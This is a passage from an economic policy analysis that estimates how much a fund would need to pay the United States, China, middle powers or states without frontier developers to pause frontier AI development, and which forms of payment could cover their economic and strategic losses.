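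One possible source is a voluntary contribution by technology companies of 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Those transactions would have to total $1.5 trillion to $7.5 trillion a year to raise $750 million. Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund* reports that Guterres has since said he will soon present recommendations for the fund. American support looks doubtful, because in September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

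Most of the other sums in the table come from *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026). Dennis and colleagues report the two $100 million commitments.

| Fund or commitment | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Fund (proposed) | $60 billion | Research, start-ups, infrastructure and governance |
| UN Global Fund for AI (proposed) | $3 billion | Skills, data and computing power |
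| Current AI | $400 million | Public datasets and open-source tools |
| US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI | $100 million | Training and access to AI |
| UK, Canada, US, Gates Foundation and African partners | $100 million | AI for development in Africa |
| Google | $37 million | AI in Africa |
| Gates Foundation and Rwanda | $7.5 million | Health, farming and education |

The largest sum is also the least certain, since the UN report warns that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Velasco and colleagues also list Microsoft investments of $300 million in South Africa and $1.7 billion in Indonesia, but Microsoft will expect to earn that money back from customers.

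All of this money would pay for AI capacity rather than restraint. The UN proposal suggests releasing money as countries reach AI milestones, so a country would receive more by building more. The UN report sorts countries into five tiers, with those that train large models at the top. Its fund would mainly help countries in the lowest two tiers, which have no frontier programme to give up.

### Access that the giver can withdraw

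A state can keep cash it has already received, but a foreign company or government can cut off its access to a model overnight. Chip sales are not much safer. The US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip for four months in 2025.

In the worked example, access was worth $800 million a year. Ten years of access has a present value of $6.2 billion at a 5% discount rate, or $3.8 billion if the payee sees a 10% chance each year that it ends for good. The payee's hospitals and offices may depend on the model by the time access ends. If replacing the model at short notice would cost $4 billion, the risk of having to do so lowers the value by another $2.1 billion, to $1.7 billion.

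Providing the access for the full ten years would cost the payers $3.1 billion. Giving the payee $1.7 billion in cash would therefore be cheaper, even if the payers intended to keep their promise.

Payers can withdraw access from a payee that cheats. But Dennis and colleagues warn that payers could also use this power to force unrelated concessions, so the payee has to trust them not to. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study based on games about an AI race, identifies making sure that parties honour such deals as a central difficulty.

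Shared control may reduce this problem. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership would find it harder than a single state to withhold its models, because its members have different interests. A payee could also receive its own copy of a model, which nobody else could switch off, but the supplier couldn't take it back if the payee broke the agreement.

### Chips and models that weaken the agreement

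Chips can train new models as well as run existing ones. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. A thousand of them would take 29 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues. A state paid enough chips to matter to its economy could therefore use them to break its promise many times over.

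Payment in chips could also give the payee a reason to race. By the arithmetic of Aarne and Petrie's model, a follower with a 40% chance of winning the race signs a treaty worth 0.6, because racing is worth only 0.54, but with a 50% chance it turns the treaty down. A payment in chips that raised its chance from 40% to 50% would therefore make it better off taking the chips and racing than keeping to the treaty. Dennis and colleagues cite research that similarly found that sharing technology with a lagging state can draw it into a race it would have avoided.

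Payers could rent out computing power instead and have the cloud provider check what customers use it for. They could also offer a model only through an online service, with limits on how users can modify it. Dennis and colleagues also discuss chips with built-in controls, but say these need much more research. Most of these safeguards bring back the first problem, because payers can usually withdraw a payment that they can monitor and restrict.

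### Profits that restraint reduces

Suppose AI companies would earn profits of $400 billion a year without restraint, and a fund receives 5% of whatever they earn. Without restraint, the fund would have $20 billion a year to distribute. If a joint pause halves profits, the fund has only $10 billion, even though the payee has also lost the use of better models. Under a permanent ban, the fund might shrink further as competition lowered the price of existing models.

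Profit shares work better if only the payee promises to stay out of frontier AI and the other countries keep developing it. The fund then still receives its $20 billion. If AI turns out to be more valuable than expected, the payee has given up more, but the fund also pays it more. But a payee with a stake in AI companies gains from faster development, so it may oppose a wider pause later.

Permit auctions are different because a tighter limit raises the price of each permit. Suppose a unit of computing power sells for $100 million minus $1 million for every unit on sale.

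| Units on sale | Price per unit | Auction revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | $20 million | $1.6 billion |
| 50 | $50 million | $2.5 billion |
| 20 | $80 million | $1.6 billion |
| 0 | – | 0 |

Moderate pacing can therefore raise more money than light pacing, but a complete halt raises none.

### Which losses each form can cover

Access to models can cover part of a payee's economic loss, L, because the payee's companies and public services get some of the benefits they would otherwise miss. It doesn't replace the profits of the payee's own AI developers, and it doesn't cover the strategic loss, S, because a government can't base its defence on a model that a rival might switch off. Money from profits or permits can cover any part of L, but it reduces S only if it buys a substitute for the lost security.

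| Form of payment | Economic loss, L | Strategic loss, S |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Partly, for users | No |
| Chips | Partly | Partly, but at the expense of restraint |
| Joint project | Partly | Partly, if members share control |
| Profit shares | Yes, if other countries keep developing | No |
| Permit revenue | Yes under pacing, no under a halt | No |
| Current funds for poorer countries | No, since they don't pay for restraint | No |

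A joint project comes closest to covering both losses, because a member with a vote and guaranteed access falls less far behind. But the leading state would have to share control of its most valuable technology. Sharing control lowers the follower's S and raises the leader's, so the leader, rather than the follower, may want to be paid.

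## Which states a plausible fund could pay

Under middle assumptions, a fund of $300 billion a year could pay for a two-year pause by a state with no frontier developer, by a middle power that has or plans one, or by the United States and China together. Paying China to hold back alone would take close to 1% of everyone else's GDP, and paying the United States to hold back alone would take more. Over ten years, the joint pause would cost more than 1% of the payers' GDP. These answers depend on guesses, and a small change in one guess reverses the answer for the joint pause.

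### The assumptions

GDP in 2026 is $32.64 trillion for the United States and $21.55 trillion for China, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), which uses the International Monetary Fund's October forecasts. The rest of the world produces about $73.8 trillion. The other two payees are invented. The state with no frontier developer has a GDP of $500 billion and a defence budget of $10 billion, and the middle power has a GDP of $3 trillion and a defence budget of $60 billion.

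| Input | How it becomes a sum of money | Section it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Economic loss, L | Each percentage point of growth lost per year costs 10.5% of a year's GDP for a two-year pause and 75% for a ten-year pause, if the country catches up over the next ten years | How much of that value a state would lose by holding back |
| Strategic loss, S | Extra defence spending during the pause and for three years after it | What strategic advantage is worth, and what past bargains reveal |
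| Risk benefit, R | Each tenth of a percentage point off the risk of catastrophe is worth 10.4% of a year's GDP | What payers would gain, and what they could raise |

The rows for L and R give a rule of thumb for a two-year pause. Losing one percentage point of growth a year costs a country about as much as it gains when the risk falls by a tenth of a percentage point.

The next table lists the low, middle and high assumptions.

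| Case | Growth lost, points a year | Extra defence spending | Risk removed by a two-year pause, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle power | 0.02 / 0.1 / 0.5 | 0% / 2% / 10% | 0 / 0.001 / 0.002 |
| China alone | 0.25 / 0.5 / 2 | 10% / 50% / 100% | 0 / 0.01 / 0.02 |
| United States alone | 0.25 / 0.5 / 2 | 10% / 50% / 100% | 0 / 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Both together | 0.5 / 1 / 2 | 0% / 2% / 10% | 0.01 / 0.1 / 0.5 |

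The middle power loses little growth because its companies can rent foreign models. A great power that pauses alone can rent some of its rival's models, but it loses that option if both pause. A pause by only one great power reduces the risk much less than a pause by both, because the other continues developing frontier AI.

The state with no developer needs a different method because it gives up only a chance of earning $10 billion a year from frontier models during the pause. That chance is 0%, 1% or 10%. Signing makes the state almost no safer, so R is zero.

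A crude assumption is that the risk removed grows in proportion to the length of the pause, so a ten-year pause removes five times as much. Scher and colleagues think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, in which case the later years could remove more risk than the early ones.

### The prices

The lowest price combines low L and S with high R, and the highest does the reverse. The inputs are far less precise than these figures, which keep extra digits so that readers can check the sums.

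| Two-year pause, $ billion (low / middle / high) | L | S | R | Reservation price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer | 0 / 0.19 / 1.86 | 0 / 0 / 0.87 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.19 / 2.73 |
| Middle power | 6 / 32 / 158 | 0 / 5 / 26 | 0 / 3 / 6 | 0 / 34 / 184 |
| China alone | 566 / 1,131 / 4,526 | 136 / 680 / 1,359 | 0 / 224 / 448 | 254 / 1,587 / 5,885 |
| United States alone | 857 / 1,714 / 6,854 | 649 / 3,247 / 6,494 | 0 / 340 / 680 | 826 / 4,621 / 13,348 |
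| Both together | 2,845 / 5,690 / 11,380 | 0 / 157 / 785 | 564 / 5,640 / 28,200 | −25,355 / 207 / 11,601 |

The middle price for the joint pause is $207 billion, with $157 billion for the United States and $50 billion for China. This total is the difference between two much larger numbers.

Under the middle assumptions, a ten-year pause costs roughly four to seven times as much as a two-year one in the first four cases, and about sixty times as much for the joint pause. The joint pause's cost increases so much because L rises sevenfold while R rises only fivefold, so R no longer cancels most of the loss.

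### Four funds

Governments pledged a total of $5.14 billion to the Multilateral Fund between 1991 and 2025, which equals a little over two days of AI capital spending in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX plan to invest up to $828 billion that year, or $2.27 billion a day. If only half of that is for AI, the pledges equal four and a half days of AI spending.

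The smallest fund in the comparison is the size of the Multilateral Fund's latest package of $695 million over three years, reported in EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The next is the size of the Green Climate Fund, one of the largest environment funds, which helps developing countries cut emissions and adapt to a warmer climate. Its board approved a record $3.26 billion in 2025, according to the fund's *15th Report of the GCF to COP*.

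| Fund | $ billion a year | Present value over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Fund size | 0.23 | 0.43 | 1.8 |
| Green Climate Fund size | 3.26 | 6.1 | 25 |
| $300 billion a year | 300 | 558 | 2,317 |
| 1% of GDP, if everyone but China pays | 1,065 | 2,037 | 9,080 |
| 1% of GDP, if everyone but the United States pays | 954 | 1,825 | 8,134 |
| 1% of GDP, if everyone but those two pays | 738 | 1,412 | 6,296 |

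The funds pay only while the pause lasts, and those set at 1% of GDP grow with the payers' economies. The next table shows the smallest fund that could cover each middle price.

| Case | Two-year price, $ billion | Smallest sufficient fund | Ten-year price, $ billion (low / middle / high) | Smallest sufficient fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frontier developer | 0.19 | Multilateral Fund size | 0 / 0.77 / 9.6 | Multilateral Fund size |
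| Middle power | 34 | $300 billion a year | 14 / 221 / 1,181 | $300 billion a year |
| China alone | 1,587 | 1% of payers' GDP | 2,096 / 8,436 / 35,275 | 1% of payers' GDP, narrowly |
| United States alone | 4,621 | None | 4,129 / 17,585 / 63,050 | None |
| Both together | 207 | $300 billion a year | −120,679 / 12,784 / 80,169 | None |

### What decides each case

The price for a state with no frontier developer depends on the chance that it would ever have built one. If that chance is 1%, the state needs $100 million a year. A fund the size of the Multilateral Fund could pay two such states, and one the size of the Green Climate Fund could pay 32. If the chance is above 2.3%, the smaller fund can't pay even one. *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) estimates that a body for sharing AI's benefits would cost $1–10 billion a year, which would cover 10 to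 100 states at $100 million each. The payers would get very little restraint for the money, because 99 of every 100 states with a 1% chance would have held back anyway.

Whether a fund could pay the middle power depends mainly on how much growth the state would lose. The Green Climate Fund's budget would be enough only if the loss were below 0.013 percentage points a year, an eighth of the middle assumption. A fund of $300 billion a year could cover a loss of up to 1.8 points, more than three times the high assumption, so it could pay this state at any value in the table. At the middle price, it could pay 16 such states for two years or ten of them for ten years.

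Some middle powers might value their position much more highly. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a joint frontier project is essential to such countries' sovereignty and national security. But the $300 billion fund could still pay for a two-year pause if S were as high as $530 billion, which is nearly nine years of the middle power's defence budget.

China's price also depends mainly on how much growth it would lose. For a two-year pause, 1% of the payers' GDP would be enough only if China lost no more than 0.7 points of growth a year. For a ten-year pause the limit is 0.54 points, barely above the middle assumption, so the table's finding that the payers could afford it has close to even odds of being right. The $300 billion fund could pay for two years only if China lost less than 0.05 points a year. China would pause without payment if it thought its pause alone would remove 0.08 points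 of risk, eight times the middle assumption.

The strategic loss alone would make a solo US pause too expensive for even the largest fund. If the pause cost the United States no income, its price would still be $2.9 trillion, and the fund could pay only $1.8 trillion. The fund could pay the full price only if raising defence spending by about 7%, instead of 50%, would make up for the lost lead. The size of the defence budget matters less. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts US defence spending at about $1 trillion this fiscal year, and using that figure instead of $1.5 trillion lowers the full price, including lost income, to $3.5 trillion, which is still too high.

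When both hold back, almost everything depends on how much they think the pause reduces the risk.

| Risk removed by a joint two-year pause | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.079 points | The price is more than 1% of the rest of the world's GDP |
| 0.079 to 0.094 points | 1% of GDP is enough, but $300 billion a year is not |
| 0.094 to 0.105 points | $300 billion a year is enough |
| Above 0.105 points | Both join without payment |

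Payment affects whether the two governments would join a two-year pause only if the pause removes between 0.079 and 0.105 percentage points of risk. Below that range they want more than a plausible fund could pay, and above it they would join unpaid. The range is very narrow given that estimates of the total risk run from almost nothing to 10% or more. For a ten-year pause, the range is 0.62 to 0.73 points. If existing models could supply half of the lost growth, both governments would join a two-year pause unpaid once it removed about 0.055 points.

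### What the payers would get for the price

A fund may be able to afford restraint that isn't worth buying. Suppose payers value their own safety at the same share of GDP as payees do, and think a payee has a 60% chance of complying.

| Two-year pause, $ billion | Middle price | Worth to the payers |
|---|---|---|
| Middle power | 34 | 78 |
| China alone | 1,587 | 664 |
| United States alone | 4,621 | 595 |
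| Both together | 207 | 4,606 |

A fund of 1% of GDP could pay for China's solo pause, but the pause costs more than twice what it is worth to the payers. It would be worth buying if it removed 0.02 points of risk instead of 0.01, and an American solo pause would be worth buying if it removed just over 0.05. The middle power is worth paying if its programme adds 0.001 points to the risk, but below about 0.0005 points the payers would spend more than they gained. Payers in poorer countries may value safety at a smaller share of GDP, which would lower every figure in the last column.

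### Overstated prices

States know the least they would accept much better than the fund does, and each gains by claiming a higher figure. Suppose ten middle powers have developers. Five would accept $34 billion each for a two-year pause and five would want $184 billion each, but all ten claim to be in the expensive group. If the fund offers $34 billion per state, it gets five states for $170 billion. To get the other five, it has to offer all ten $184 billion, or $1.84 trillion in total. Adding those five states therefore costs another $1.67 trillion, or $334 billion each, nearly twice what they would have accepted.

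Competition between sellers usually solves this problem. If the fund needed only four of the ten, it could pay each winner the lowest losing bid. A state that could accept $34 billion would gain nothing by asking for more, and it might lose its place. But a fund that wants every potential developer to stop can't turn any of them away, and no other state can substitute for the United States or China.

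A better response is to set the payment by a formula based on things outsiders can measure. Curl notes that the International Maritime Organization sets its members' dues by the tonnage of their merchant fleets. An AI fund could similarly use a country's stock of advanced chips and its AI companies' revenue as of a fixed past date. The formula would overpay some states and offer others too little to persuade them, but states would have much less room to exaggerate.

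R is harder to measure, because it depends on what a government believes. A government that wanted a larger payment would have a reason to play down the danger of AI in public, which could weaken support for safety rules at home. The problem is worst in the joint case, where R determines the price. Payers could look at what the government does about AI risks at home, since one that already imposes costly safety rules on its own companies will find it hard to claim it isn't worried.

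### Paying states that threaten to build

If a fund pays more to states that are closer to building frontier AI, other states may start programmes so that they can be paid to stop them. The state with no developer could increase its price for a ten-year pause from $0.77 billion to at least $7.7 billion by raising its chance of success from 1% to 10%. North Korea's bargains over its nuclear programme show that a government can collect some benefits this way, even if the payers later regret it.

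Building a leading computing cluster as a bluff would cost a state almost three times what it would gain, given Abecassis and colleagues' projection that such a cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028. The larger risk is a cheap bluff, such as a national strategy with a few hundred researchers, which payers might not be able to tell from a serious plan.

Payers can reduce the incentive by setting a cut-off date and paying nothing for programmes that began after talks did. They can also pay every state of a similar size the same amount, whether or not it has threatened anything. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a treaty proposal, describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty roughly as a deal in which states without nuclear weapons gave up the option of building them and could use nuclear power as compensation. Any state could claim that benefit without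 first starting a weapons programme. The drawback is that payers would also fund states that were never going to build anything. At $100 million a year each, 150 states would cost $15 billion a year, almost five times the Green Climate Fund's record.

A cut-off date would not stop a state that starts late and really intends to build frontier AI. Payers would have to threaten that state instead of paying it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries slow each other's AI programmes by threatening to sabotage them. This would need no fund, but Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high. They also doubt that the arrangement would stay stable, because it works only while rivals can see and reach each other's projects. Some overpayment to states that are bluffing may be acceptable by comparison.

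### Yearly payments and lump sums

A payment that is fair today may be too small in five years if AI becomes more valuable. The middle power's ten-year price of $221 billion is equivalent to $28.6 billion a year. If the growth it gives up doubled after five years, it would want roughly twice as much to continue and could give notice and reopen the talks. Paying the whole $221 billion at the start would settle the price, but the state would then have no future payments to lose by breaking its promise.

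Payers can give a state more reason to keep the agreement to the end by withholding part of the money until then. Suppose they pay $20 billion a year and put another $67 billion into an account at the start. At 5% interest, the account grows to about $108 billion, which the state receives only if it holds back for the full ten years. The total cost is $221 billion in present value, the same as under equal yearly payments. But a state that broke the agreement just before the last payment would lose $128 billion, compared with $28.6 billion under equal payments.

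If AI became so valuable that $128 billion no longer mattered, the deposit would fail too. Payers could guard against this by tying the yearly payment to the revenue of AI companies elsewhere, so that it rises with what the state gives up. This would work for a middle power that holds back while others continue, but not in a joint pause, because there would be no newer models whose revenue could be used to set the payment.

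Treaty law can make it a little harder for states to leave. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state cite a fundamental change of circumstances as a reason to leave only if the parties did not foresee it. If a treaty said that AI might become far more valuable, states could not later cite that change as a reason to leave. But states like to have a way out, and the four months' notice Finke proposes is already shorter than most of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

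Payers renegotiate as well. In May 2026 the United Kingdom halved its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, from £1.6 billion to £0.8 billion, according to GCF Watch's *DAILY UPDATES* (2026). Climate Funds Update (2026) reports that the United States had already cancelled all its outstanding pledges to the fund. A deposit protects the payee against this because the money has already left the payers' budgets. The payee would still need to trust whoever held the account, and a government that remembers Iran's frozen assets would not accept a bank in a payer's country.

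### Restraint in exchange for restraint

Some supporters of a slowdown think the United States and China would not need to be paid, because each would get the other's restraint in return. The price above for a two-year American pause falls from $4.6 trillion if the United States pauses alone to $157 billion if China pauses too, so China's restraint is worth about $4.5 trillion to the United States. American restraint is worth about $1.5 trillion to China. The American figure is more than twice what 1% of everyone else's GDP would raise in two years, so no plausible fund could replace this exchange, which would cost other countries nothing.

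Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post written before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, makes the economic case for this view. It argues that businesses are years away from making full use of current models, so a negotiated pause would let revenue catch up while AI companies spent less on equipment. If so, the loss of growth in the first two years would be small, and half a point would be a better middle assumption than one. L would fall to $2.8 trillion, and both countries would join without payment and gain about $2.6 trillion between them. The argument is much weaker for a ten-year pause, because businesses would have caught up with the old models by then.

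The main objection is that neither government has made the exchange. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of mid-2025, the two governments were not worried enough about superintelligent AI to agree to a halt, although the researchers think a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. The talks and the pledge on military AI that the two leaders have agreed to since then required little of either country, so they are weak evidence of what either would want in return for a real pause. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military pledge will work.

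Distrust could also explain the lack of a deal. If each side saw only an even chance that the other would keep its word, it would value the other's restraint much less, and the American price would rise back towards the cost of pausing alone. Inspectors would then help more than cash, and they would cost much less. Curl estimated $50–500 million a year for an international body that enforces AI standards. Even ten times the upper figure would be $10 billion over the two years, about a twentieth of the $207 billion price.

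An equal pause might also suit China better than the United States, which would give up the chance to extend its lead. China, rather than a fund, could compensate the United States for this. Suppose the United States expects a joint pause to remove 0.1 points of risk and China expects it to remove 0.15. The United States would still want $157 billion to join, which China could pay out of its gain of about $1.1 trillion. China could pay in trade concessions, such as secure supplies of rare earths, which Congress might find easier to accept than money.

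A deal between the United States and China would raise the price of paying other states to hold back. If both stopped, a middle power outside the deal could hope to take the lead, so the payment it required would rise towards the high estimate of $184 billion for two years. A fund of $300 billion a year could pay only three states at that price, compared with 16 at the middle estimate. The United States and China could hold the price down by denying advanced chips to states that refused to sign.
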